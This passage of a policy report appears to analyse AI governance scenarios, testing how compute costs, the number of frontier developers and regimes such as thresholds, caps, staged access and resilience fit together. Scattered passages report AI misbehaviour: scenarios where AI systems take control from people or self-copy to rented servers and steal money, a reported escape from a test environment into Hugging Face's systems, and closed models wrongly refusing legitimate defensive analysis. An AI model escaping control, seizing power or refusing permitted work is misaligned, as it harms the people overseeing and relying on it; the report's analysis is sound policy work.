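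The axis for ownership, access and constraints also included compute requirements. These were high at the "controlled access" end, where big technology companies owned most systems, and low at the "open access" end, where there were more start-ups and open-source developers. Because the claim that expensive training leads to few developers was built into the axis, pairwise tests could not examine it, and the 32 combinations left out expensive training with many developers and cheap training with few.

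The experts' reasoning didn't always depend on a link between open access and low compute requirements. They thought that low capability fitted well with open access because open-source developers would catch up if progress slowed. That could happen even if training stayed expensive, but the axis still paired open access with low compute requirements. GO-Science acknowledged that reducing each uncertainty to two extremes was unrealistically simple, and restored some of the detail when it wrote the full scenarios.

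In the 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science moved constraints on compute, data and algorithms to the capability axis, which they correlate with more directly. It also made job losses a separate uncertainty and scored all six uncertainties from 1 to 5. Scenarios can now combine a shortage of compute with different numbers of developers. For example, compute constraints slow progress in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, and both score 1 for capability, but Slow Burn scores 3 for the distribution of AI and Open Frontier scores 5.

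The new capability axis concerns whether developers have enough compute to keep progress going. That depends on the supply of chips as well as on how many a given capability needs, so the axis still doesn't measure compute intensity. A scenario in which training needs many chips and chips are plentiful could get the same score as one in which training needs few and chips are scarce.

The distribution axis also combines several measures: how many developers compete at the frontier, how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and how much AI costs to use. In 2026 AI was concentrated by the first measure, since only a few developers led, but more widely distributed by the second, since the best open-weight models were just months behind.

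### Why many companies compete in Open Frontier

In the Open Frontier scenario, training remains expensive, export controls and conflict in East Asia restrict the supply of chips, and progress slows after 2028. Businesses can't get enough computing power to use the best proprietary systems freely, and they don't need those systems for most of their work, so they switch to open-weight models that take less compute to run. The leading companies lose value, which sets off a wider market correction, and by 2030 American, European and Chinese providers compete with one another.

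A chip shortage alone wouldn't produce this result. In the earlier example of a leader with 100 times its follower's compute, neither budget changed, yet the follower stayed two years behind. A shortage stops the leader's advantage from growing but doesn't remove it.

To catch up, the follower would also have to copy the leader's results, or the leader would have to get less and less from its extra compute. The Government Office for Science mostly gives a commercial explanation, that customers stop paying for the best model. In Open Frontier, proprietary systems still drive the most advanced research, so the former leaders may keep a technical lead that has lost much of its market value. In this report's terms, that is close to the mixed case with a stalled frontier.

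In Transformation Economy, another of the 2026 scenarios, by contrast, better algorithms and more energy and compute make AI much cheaper to run, but only two American companies can afford to train the leading systems. Open-weight models are about 18 months behind.

### How CFG left compute out of its nine parameters

CFG started with 25 parameters and kept nine that it considered relevant to major decisions and as independent of one another as possible. Each has a yes-or-no answer, so there are 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers across all nine parameters and 144 pairs of answers from two different parameters.

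Chip supply was among the parameters CFG dropped. CFG classed it as an "upstream" driver, one that affects the future through another parameter, because a shortage would make AI systems less likely to automate AI research. But a shortage could also change which developers can lead. Without a parameter for chips or compute intensity, nobody could test whether a front-runner or a treaty was consistent with a particular assumption about compute.

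CFG returned to compute after choosing its scenarios, when it estimated the largest training run in each. In these estimates, compute initially grows 2.5-fold a year in the slowest group of scenarios and 3.5-fold in the fastest. Because CFG derived the estimates from the scenarios' stories, they could illustrate a scenario but not rule one out.

One of the nine parameters does involve compute, counting an open-weight model as powerful only above 10²⁷ FLOP. That threshold was already too strict in 2026. GPT-5 wouldn't have counted even if OpenAI had published its weights, and Kimi K2.5, which scored about the same as GPT-5, used roughly 1/170 of the threshold.

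CFG then looked for pairs and triplets of values to exclude, and describes four.

| Excluded combination | CFG's reason | Kind of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| No automated AI research and no reliable way to align highly capable AI with its developer's goals | Alignment matters less if AI is less capable | Relevance |
| A US-China arms race without automated AI research | AI would probably not become a high enough security priority | Empirical |
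| Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse | Misuse matters more for policy | Relevance |
| A clear front-runner and a narrow US lead over China, without a multilateral agreement | All three can't be true together | Consistency |

These four exclusions reduce the 512 combinations to 210. The rest of the narrowing, to roughly ten initial storylines, came from CFG's judgements about which combinations were similar and which mattered most for policy. CFG says it left out harmless open-weight models for reasons other than being unlikely, so their absence from the set doesn't mean they are impossible.

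CFG excludes scenarios that combine a clear front-runner with a narrow US lead. This exclusion depends on what counts as a narrow lead, which CFG defines in two opposite ways. In the list of parameters, it means that the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one, but in the explanation of the exclusion, it means that the United States is at least a year ahead. A clear front-runner is at least a year ahead of its competitors. The next table shows whether each kind of front-runner could coexist with the US lead under each definition.

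| Front-runner | US lead of less than a year | US lead of at least a year |
|---|---|---|
| An American company | Impossible | Always true |
| A Chinese company | Technically possible, since the US is behind | Impossible |
| A multilateral consortium | Possible | Possible |

The exclusion makes more sense under the list's wording. An American front-runner can't be both more and less than a year ahead of its Chinese rivals. But a consortium created by treaty could lead everyone while the best American company was only slightly ahead of the best Chinese one, which would explain why CFG allows the combination when there is an agreement. Under the other wording, the same exclusion would remove one of the simplest single-leader scenarios, in which one American company is a year ahead of everyone else and there is no treaty, even though that scenario is consistent.

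The rule for excluding open-weight models has a similar error. CFG writes that it left out scenarios with powerful open-weight models *without* large-scale misuse, but the values it lists are "Powerful open-weight models = 1" and "Guardrails against misuse = 0". A zero means the guardrails are inadequate, so these values exclude the dangerous scenarios CFG wanted to keep. The guardrails parameter also covers only closed models and biological design tools, so it is a poor indicator of how people would misuse an open-weight model.

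These are probably drafting errors and may not have affected the finished stories. Ritchey calls the consistency check a "garbage detector" because vague or badly defined parameters become obvious when people try to compare them. But the check works only if everyone uses the same definitions at every step.

### A grid for compute, actors and rules

Convergence Analysis, a research group that reviewed scenario methods for AI, describes a study by Hua and Belfield of how well EU competition law would work in different futures. Hua and Belfield treated the relative importance of algorithms, compute and data as one parameter, and the number of actors with similar capabilities as another. With three more parameters, they had 486 possible combinations. But they assessed the law against one parameter at a time, so they couldn't see how the parameters might interact.

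Kilian and colleagues went much further, with 14 parameters and about 15 million combinations. They asked experts to forecast each parameter and used morphological analysis to find four scenarios that captured clusters of answers. Convergence Analysis points out that these scenarios are only as reliable as the forecasts behind them.

Three parameters are enough to test the arguments about compute, leadership and regulation.

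| Parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Compute case | High-intensity; mixed; low-intensity |
| Actor structure | One developer stays clearly ahead; a few exchange the lead; many are roughly level |
| Regime | No binding rules; national compute thresholds; a verified international cap; control of release and access; resilience to misuse |

"A few" means up to about ten developers, and "many" means dozens or more. Only organisations that train frontier models count, so a company that downloads and runs someone else's model doesn't. A follower that always remains several months behind doesn't count either, because the compute case already describes how cheaply others can follow.

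Control of release and access means rules on who may publish a model's weights and who may use the model, and protection against theft. Resilience to misuse means assuming that dangerous capabilities will spread and trying to limit the damage, for instance by repairing software flaws faster.

The grid has 3 × 3 × 5 = 45 combinations and (3 × 3) + (3 × 5) + (3 × 5) = 39 pairs. Because its three parameters are closely connected, it is easy to count the same problem twice. Ritchey warns that two parameters may constrain each other only through a third, and that treating such a link as direct can eliminate possible scenarios. For example, someone might reject compute thresholds in the low-intensity case because there would be too many developers to supervise. That objection concerns the number of developers, so it belongs in the comparison between actors and regimes. The direct problem with cheap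 training is that a threshold might miss the dangerous runs, even if there were few developers.

### Which actor structures fit which compute case

Nine of the 39 pairs match a compute case with an actor structure.

| Compute case | One | A few | Many |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-intensity | Conditional | Fits | Impossible |
| Mixed | Conditional | Fits | Conditional |
| Low-intensity | Conditional | Conditional | Fits |

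"Fits" means that the pair needs no special circumstances. "Conditional" means that something other than compute has to produce or preserve the actor structure.

**In the high-intensity case**, there are naturally only a few leaders, because each needs an enormous budget and nobody can catch up cheaply. The Transformation Economy scenario, for example, has two.

A single leader is possible, but the cost of training excludes only poorly funded competitors. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency triples each year for everyone and that a rival also triples its physical compute. The rival's effective compute then grows ninefold a year, so a leader would need about nine times the rival's compute to stay a year ahead. At the end of 2025, the largest of the five leading American developers had less than three times the compute of the smallest. A single lasting leader would therefore probably need a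 merger, a state project that pooled the country's chips, or an event that cut rivals off from their chips. An important method that the leader kept secret could also be enough.

There can't be many leaders in this case, by definition, because only a handful of organisations can afford to reach the frontier or catch up with it. Ruling out this pair limits how many organisations can train a frontier model, but it doesn't limit how many can use one that a leader has published.

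**In the mixed case**, a few leaders fit again, with cheaper followers behind them. This is roughly the situation in 2026.

A single leader would find it harder to stay ahead in this case. It would have to recover the cost of each advance before others copied it, unless a government or another business covered that cost. A long lead would also take more compute than in the high-intensity case, because followers improve faster. Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency near the frontier rises tenfold a year. At that rate, if the rival also triples its compute each year, the leader needs 30 times as much compute as the rival to stay a year ahead. It might do better to keep its strongest models private, so that nobody could learn from their answers.

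In the mixed case, many developers could be level only if the frontier stopped moving for longer than followers need to catch up, as it more or less does in Open Frontier. At the lags of 2026, a pause of about a year might be enough for developers already following closely. Dozens of organisations would also have to be willing to follow, and in 2026 only a few companies were following closely.

**In the low-intensity case**, there could be many leaders because compute no longer keeps anyone out. There could also be only a few, since good engineers, specialised data and paying customers could all remain scarce.

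A single leader is possible only if it has something that others can't quickly buy or copy. This would most likely be a secret method, as in Byrnes's prediction of a new kind of AI that needs little compute. The pairing of one leader with low compute is the least stable of the nine, because a single leak could let hundreds of organisations use the method. The leader would have to keep the method secret or use its head start to hold the others back.

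Expensive training therefore means there can't be many leaders, so the expensive-training argument from the start of this report is right about their number, at least by definition. The cheap-training argument needs evidence that nothing else would keep competitors away, because there could still be only a few leaders even if training were cheap.

Only one of the nine pairs is impossible, and excluding it removes five of the 45 combinations, far less than the usual 90% or more, although these are only the first nine pairs. Ritchey finds that models of the distant future often keep many combinations because it is hard to exclude anything with confidence. The grades are more informative than the exclusion because they separate the 40 remaining combinations into 15 with a pair that fits without special circumstances and 25 that depend on a condition a scenario writer would have to explain.

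### What pairwise checks miss

Three assumptions can conflict even if each pair is compatible. For example, a law requiring developers to publish their training methods is compatible with cheap training, and also with a single leader whose advantage comes from owning the most chips. Cheap training is compatible with a single leader if that leader has a secret method. But all three can't last together, because the law would reveal the method and rivals could afford to use it.

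With three parameters, scenario builders can solve this by reading each surviving combination as a whole. Larger sets are harder to check. CFG's nine parameters produce 672 triplets of values, more than the 512 complete combinations, so checking every triplet would save no work. CFG found the conflict involving the front-runner by examining selected triplets instead.

Pairwise checks also ignore time. Ritchey explains that they test whether two conditions can exist together, not whether one causes the other. They can't show whether a world would last or how it could come about. For example, many developers might have similar capabilities during a pause in progress, but a few might pull ahead as soon as the pause ended. Barnett's dependency table partly addresses these limits by tracing how one loss of control could lead to another.

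Writing a scenario year by year can also reveal events that could not happen in the order described. CFG drafted its scenarios this way and revised them in response to new developments. After DeepSeek and Alibaba released competitive open-weight models, it added to its Take-off scenario an ending in which developers are spread across more countries.

The judgements also depend on who makes them. Ritchey has given the same parameters to different groups and used their disagreements to study how a group's membership affects its answers. He recommends an outside facilitator with no stake in the problem, and a written reason for every judgement that isn't obvious.

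CFG consulted 20 experts and excluded people with direct ties to industry. This protected the exercise from commercial interests, but it may have left out some of the people who know most about training costs. CFG accepts that judgements of plausibility vary between people and that its panel probably underrepresented some views.

A shared expectation can be harder to notice than a conflict of interest. In its background analysis, CFG expected open-weight developers to be less likely to stay near the frontier if progress was fast, because closed laboratories would use their AI to extend their lead and governments would intervene. Assessors who agreed might reject any scenario that combined rapid progress with strong open-weight models, and the remaining scenarios would then seem to confirm their view. By late 2026, progress had been rapid and the best open-weight models were still only months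 behind. This doesn't refute the expectation, since the feedback CFG had in mind may only be starting, but it is a good reason to grade the combination as conditional instead of ruling it out.

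## Which combinations hold together if the frontier stays expensive?

If frontier models stay expensive both to train and to reproduce, a few developers will probably lead, and governments can either supervise them through national compute thresholds or leave them alone. A verified international cap and a single dominant project are also possible, but both need political conditions that high costs don't create.

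The table shows whether each regime holds together in this high-intensity case. It has no entry for a field of many developers, which this case excludes by definition, and it takes a single leader's position as given.

| Regime | One developer clearly ahead | A few developers |
|---|---|---|
| No binding rules | Conditional: its own government has to leave it alone | Fits |
| National compute thresholds | Conditional: the regulator has to be independent of the developer | Fits |
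| Verified international cap | Conditional: rivals have to accept or share the leader's position | Conditional: rival states have to want a cap and be able to check it |
| Control of release and access | Fits | Conditional: every developer has to protect its weights |
| Resilience to misuse | Fits | Fits |

Control of release and access has a good chance of working if the frontier stays expensive, because outsiders who can't get a model's weights can't cheaply train a substitute. But a single theft can defeat it. In Arms Race, a scenario in CFG's *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn et al., 2025), China steals the weights of several American models with an insider's help and has caught up by June 2027. It then falls somewhat behind again because it lacks the infrastructure and practical knowledge to build on what it stole. But if a stolen model can already help someone build a weapon, the thief may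 not need to keep up with the frontier, so preparing for misuse is still worthwhile.

### A few companies under national thresholds

This combination needs the least international agreement. A handful of companies do all the largest training runs, each can afford to comply, and a threshold just below the size of those runs exempts almost everyone else. Because followers can't cheaply reproduce the results, regulators also have time to lower the threshold before anyone can train a dangerous model beneath it.

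The American research organisation RAND has described a similar world. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) presents eight scenarios based on published research and 26 interviews. All concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. In one, "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", the United States and the EU agree on a common approach to regulation, companies deploy AGI quickly in both markets, and the allies deny chips and data to their adversaries. This works only while the allies cooperate, since the United States doesn't control the chip supply chain alone.

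National rules that slow companies down are harder to sustain than rules that only collect information about them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A government that expects this may keep its reporting rules but won't readily stop a training run.

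### A few companies with no binding rules

High costs can keep a market concentrated without government help. In CFG's Big AI scenario, three American companies control about 85% of the market for advanced AI by mid-2027. Newcomers can't raise the billions of dollars needed for training, and the leaders also own the cloud services and office software through which most customers use AI. Investors stop funding challengers, so market competition doesn't threaten the leaders' position.

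The greater threat comes from how the companies behave. In RAND's scenario The AGI Coup, a few well-funded companies race to deploy AGI, and those that take more care fall behind. Their systems develop goals of their own and cooperate to take control away from people. Pavel and colleagues list this among their one-actor futures, but the scenario involves several companies under competitive pressure. Expensive training limits how many companies can join such a race, but it doesn't slow down those that do.

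In the Cold War 2 scenario, AGI stays so expensive that only large companies and states can build it. The United States and China try to deny each other chips and research but end up with roughly equal systems. Neither can dominate the other, but they barely cooperate on safety, and their automated weapons make an accidental war more likely.

### Two rival states under a verified cap

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, have drafted an agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe, which they think could take decades. They define superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead the coalition and initially be the only members of its executive council.

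| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No restriction |

People could keep using existing models. But anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using supply-chain records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until tamper-resistant devices could do some of the checking.

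The limit on chips supports the limit on training. At 30% of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about 24 days to perform 10²² operations and 6.6 years to perform 10²⁴. An unmonitored cluster could therefore break the approval rule quite easily, but would need years to break the ban.

Better algorithms would change this. If the compute needed for a capability fell threefold a year, after two years the same 16 chips could reach in about nine months a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. If it fell tenfold a year, they could do it in 24 days. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for inspectors to interview. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

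The proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is very low. DeepSeek's R1 used about four times as much compute, and Kimi K2.5 nearly six times as much. If training stays expensive, superintelligence will presumably take far more compute than the cap allows, and states could safely allow larger models than these. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. Their cap is partly meant to protect against the high-intensity case being wrong, but it would prevent almost all new general-purpose models.

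Even a well-designed cap needs states that want to keep it. Suppose, for illustration, that a state would gain b by secretly breaking the cap. Doing so would add a probability q of a catastrophe that would cost the state D. Other states would detect the violation with probability d and impose a penalty s. The state has a reason to comply if

b < qD + ds.

Expensive training raises d, because large sites are easier to find. It doesn't change leaders' beliefs about the danger of AI, which determine q. If leaders think the danger is negligible, only detection and punishment can deter them from breaking an agreement, and they may see no reason to sign one.

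A cap is workable only if there are few developers, but having few developers doesn't make countries willing to adopt one. *The Closing Window* points out that agreement becomes harder as AI development spreads to more countries, because each has to be satisfied. Yet in 2025, when two countries had most of the frontier developers, Scher and colleagues judged that neither was worried enough to stop. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) analyses the race as a series of games and finds that shared catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

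Scenario writers often use an accident to create that shared concern. In RAND's The Corked Bottle, a serious AI malfunction leads to a treaty, but inspections are patchy and both the United States and China secretly carry on. In CFG's Diplomacy, an AI system copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000 before anyone stops it. The two countries later agree to restrict the public release of stronger models but not their internal development, partly because they can verify a limit on releases. In one ending, the United States allows a twelve-month trial of research agents, and China does the same within days. These stories show that a treaty could fail through open relaxation as well as secret cheating, though they aren't evidence that one would fail.

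Verification is a problem even for states that want a deal. In Arms Race, China proposes a pause on military AI when it is behind, and the United States refuses because it couldn't check that China was complying. Chips that count their own operations would help, but nobody has built them yet. Ansari argues that such devices don't have to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can tell when someone has tried to tamper with them. This standard is more realistic and closer to the one nuclear inspectors use.

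The agreement would also leave the chips in place, so a state could openly withdraw and soon start training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that dismantling the chips and their supply chain might give the world a decade or more of warning, but they decided against it to preserve the benefits of existing AI. Keeping the chips makes the agreement easier to accept but leaves less time to respond if it collapses.

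### One national or multinational project

A government could create a single leader by merging its top companies, but that might not secure a long lead. At the end of 2025, the five leading American developers together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, around six times as many as all Chinese companies owned. If algorithmic efficiency and the rival's computing power each tripled every year, as in an earlier example, a sixfold advantage would give a lead of about ten months. The lead would be shorter after counting the chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, but longer if the merged company kept its methods secret.

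In RAND's The New '90s, the United States leads by more than a year. The US government takes direct control of AI development because AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them. Export controls, strict lab security and large-scale chip production help keep rivals behind. The scenario also assumes the United States depends much less on other countries than in Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads.

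A secure lead can provoke the country that is losing, so the chip controls that keep one project ahead can also make its position more dangerous. In the scenario Mushroom Cloud Computing, China fears permanent decline as the American lead grows and chip controls damage its economy, so it considers taking Taiwan by force. Pavel and colleagues note that this scenario depends on the controls working. If the controls failed, many countries would probably develop AGI and this conflict would be less likely.

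Some futures with one dominant state don't depend on expensive training. In Authoritarian Advantage, China gains power mainly by using AI widely for surveillance, industry and foreign influence. Its main assumption is that AGI helps authoritarian governments more than democratic ones, which could be true or false whatever training costs.

Several countries could instead share one project. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that most of the benefit would come from a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, and from protection against the leading country becoming a dictatorship. The proposal follows the example of Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States would run the project day to day, and the other members would have real influence over a few decisions.

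An international project can have a monopoly only if someone stops everyone else, so it amounts to a cap with one exemption. It would need much the same inspections as the MIRI agreement, and countries outside it would need a reason to accept them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests giving those countries major benefits from AGI and credible promises to respect their sovereignty, and recommends making the arrangement explicitly temporary. Such a project could also follow the MIRI agreement, since Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting their ban.

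### Why many leaders would need public compute

Dozens of independent leaders would need someone else to pay for their compute. At the end of 2025, SpaceXAI was the smallest of the five American leaders. Giving 24 developers as much compute as it had would take about 15 million H100-equivalents, or three-quarters of the world's AI compute at the time. At Colossus 2's cost per unit of compute, the data centres would cost about $480 billion, and governments would have to keep spending as the private leaders expanded.

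Developers could take turns on a shared public machine instead. A data centre the size of Colossus 2 could complete about 21 training runs the size of Grok 4's in a year. At OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took between about 10% and 23% of research compute. If that share held for the developers using the centre, it could support only two to five of them, each doing one such run a year along with the rest of their research, and would have no capacity left to serve their customers.

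A developer that shares compute isn't fully independent if a public body can refuse its next training run. This arrangement would help a regulator, because the public body could require safety tests before granting access, but it would give whoever allocates the compute a great deal of power.

CFG's narratives include two possible uses for the EU's proposed Gigafactories, very large AI data centres. In Big AI, they match the largest American sites in computing capacity, but European AI remains 12 to 18 months behind because of bureaucracy, supply delays and poor coordination between countries. In Diplomacy, the European Commission reserves 35% of their capacity for research on AI safety and security. Supporting this research is easier, because researchers can test and study models without each building one at the frontier. Public compute could therefore add one or two leaders or many independent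 critics, but producing dozens of leaders would take an extraordinary effort.

### Does concentration make rules easier to capture?

The main objection to relying on a few developers is that they may become too powerful to regulate. In Silicon Blackmail, one of the endings to Big AI, European companies depend on three American AI providers. When the EU tries to strengthen its data protection rules, the providers jointly warn that they may reduce their services or leave, and the EU backs down. They then use the same threat against American states, none of which wants to lose access while its neighbours keep it.

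This scenario depends on customers having no alternative, which is more likely if nobody can cheaply reproduce a leading model. The threat would be weaker if the providers competed for customers that one of them abandoned, but three providers can coordinate fairly easily. *The Closing Window* notes that AI companies already lobby against regulation, and that one apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics. Lobbying shows that companies will spend money to influence the rules, though it doesn't prove that they control regulators.

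Governments can misuse concentration too. The MIRI agreement would gather chips in monitored sites and track AI researchers, and Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers. They argue that the alternative is worse, because a private company might build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. They also propose multilateral oversight, narrow legal powers and transparency, and point out that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict nuclear research.

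The comparison is persuasive only to someone who thinks superintelligence is likely and that its owners could control it. Anyone who doubts either belief would be accepting intrusive powers, perhaps for decades, to avoid a danger that may never arrive. Mutual inspection by the United States and China would also do little to protect their own citizens, because each government has a reason to catch the other cheating but not much reason to stop it from using the system against domestic opponents.

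A single project makes the problem worse because it removes the competitors that might limit its power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively concludes that merging Western efforts would be bad for this reason. The effect on the race with China is unclear. Western companies would no longer race each other, but China might speed up or try to sabotage the project, and an American government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might find it harder to slow down.

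Keeping several developers may make it harder to maintain high safety standards. Forethought's *AI centralization and the One Ring* concedes this, although it deliberately presents only the case against a single project. *An international project to develop AGI*, also from Forethought, favours a shared project overall but raises the concern that it could be more bureaucratic, make worse decisions and concentrate more power than well-regulated private companies.

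Another response is to spread ownership instead of development. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes that one or more companies build AGI within a government framework while investors around the world own shares in them. The case for this is strongest if AGI is close, because companies and stock markets already exist, while an international project would have to start from nothing. Wide shareholding would distribute the profits and some of the votes, but a regulator would still have the same few companies to oversee.

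Taxing the leaders has a similar limitation. In Licensed Utopia, another ending to Diplomacy, a treaty allows companies to build advanced AI under licence, charges them a 25% tax and divides the money among the member countries. Only a few companies get licences, and people still worry about their power.

A government is better protected if it doesn't depend on any single company. It needs inspectors who don't rely on developers for information, and public services that can switch suppliers. Both are easier to arrange with a few competing companies than with a single project. This is a reason to prefer national thresholds where they are strict enough for the danger.

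## Which rules work if the frontier is expensive to reach but cheap to follow?

When leading is expensive but following is cheap, the most useful rules require the leaders to test their models, report dangerous capabilities and give defenders access first. These rules can't stop a capability from spreading, but they can give everyone else a few months to prepare. Governments therefore also need measures that limit the damage once many people have the capability.

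The table shows how well each regime fits, taking the number of leaders as given.

| Regime | One developer clearly ahead | A few developers | Many roughly level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No binding rules | Conditional: its government has to leave it alone | Fits | Fits |
| National compute thresholds | Conditional: the regulator has to be independent of the developer | Fits, for duties on leaders | Conditional: the threshold has to keep falling |
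| Verified international cap | Conditional: rivals have to accept the leader's position, and the cap has to keep falling | Conditional: rival states have to want a cap, and it has to keep falling | Conditional: as for a few, and it can't undo what many already have |
| Control of release and access | Conditional: followers have to hold back too | Conditional: followers have to hold back too | Conditional: dozens of developers have to comply |
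| Resilience to misuse | Fits | Fits | Fits |

A cap is harder to sustain here than in the high-intensity case. It would stop the leaders from reaching the next capability, so followers would have nothing new to copy. But followers would soon catch up to the existing frontier, and as methods improved, they could pass it with training runs below the cap.

### Why a threshold catches only the first model

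Suppose a leader reaches a dangerous capability with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twice California's threshold. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, a follower needs about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach the same capability four months later, just under that threshold. Sixteen months after the leader, the compute needed is also below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

The compute needed to reach a given capability falls over time, so a government that wants to keep that capability from terrorists has to watch smaller and smaller training runs. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon took less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

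A rule that counts only pre-training compute can also miss improvements made in post-training. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai says it built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. Such a rule would have treated the two models as identical, although GLM-5.3 was much better at hacking.

Toner calls the interval between the first model with a capability and its widely available equivalents an "adaptation buffer". In that time, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Heim and Pilz call it the "critical period" and stress that its value depends on leading developers warning governments early. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal of adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent.

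### Four months to repair the software

Suppose a leader's model can find and exploit a new class of software flaw, and a follower publishes an equally capable model four months later. In a real case with about this lag, CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

Defenders have to find the flaws, write the fixes and get people to install them. If finding takes f months, fixing takes r months, and half of the remaining unprotected machines install the fix every h months, the share still exposed after a lag of L months is

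2^(−(L − f − r)/h), as long as L is at least f + r.

The next table assumes, for illustration, that finding the flaws takes one month and that h is also one month.

| Lag | Still exposed if fixing takes two months | Still exposed if fixing takes three months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 50% | 100% |
| 4.5 months | 35% | 71% |
| 6 months | 13% | 25% |
| 12 months | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Three months is a realistic limit for a difficult fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives a company 90 days to repair one. It then waits another 30 days for users to install the fix before publishing the details. These periods add up to the whole four months, not counting the time it took to find the flaw.

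By this calculation, an extra two weeks would protect about 30% of the machines that would otherwise be exposed, so even short delays are worth having. The last few per cent of machines would take much longer to update than the table implies, because browsers often update themselves within days while some industrial equipment runs old software for years. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed.

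The first large test of this approach began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks on its own. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone, about five months after the announcement. That is a big head start in finding flaws, but the count doesn't measure how many machines were safe by then.

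Preparing for some dangers would require a longer lag between frontier models and those that follow. Toner suggests preparing for biological attacks with broad-spectrum antivirals, stockpiles of protective equipment, screening of DNA orders and better disease monitoring, all of which take far longer to put in place than a software update. Heim and Pilz also warn that in biotechnology, even a better model may not be enough to defend against a worse one.

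### Testing, reporting and staged access

If leaders have to test their models for dangerous capabilities and report what they find, governments learn when the preparation time has started. Without that duty, a leader could discover a dangerous capability and keep it secret while followers worked towards the same result, and defenders would lose months they could have used to prepare.

The United States introduced a limited form of model review in 2026. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, an executive order in June let the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release. In August the White House told companies that developers would submit models voluntarily and that the reviews would cover only closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*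 (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption for open models.

The exemption does little harm while open models only match capabilities that closed models have already demonstrated. The exemption would be a serious gap if an open-weight developer reached a dangerous capability first, because the developer couldn't withdraw the published weights. Xinhua's sources said open models might have to undergo review later if they made a breakthrough.

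Staged access uses the preparation time. OpenAI's Daybreak is a programme like Glasswing. At first the two companies chose who could take part, but *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, describes how the White House began deciding which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases. In the same week in July, the administration set up a clearinghouse with private companies to deal with software vulnerabilities.

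A staged release can leave out people who need the model. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) recounts that leading closed models refused to help analyse the attack because their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as hacking. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. Its account comes from an author who works for Reflection, a company that has lobbied for open weights, but any staged release faces this problem. Defenders need access before an emergency, with safeguards that allow them to do their jobs.

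Governments can also restrict access too broadly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The order showed how much control a government has over a hosted model, but it cut off defenders along with everyone else.

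Followers can also give access in stages. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reported that Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments and held back the weights for two weeks. Under the table's assumptions, a two-week delay is long enough to matter, but two more months would have mattered much more.

### The argument over open weights

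The obvious way to gain more time is to stop followers from publishing their weights. In the summer of 2026, American officials considered restricting Chinese open-weight models, partly because of claims that their developers had distilled American ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare.

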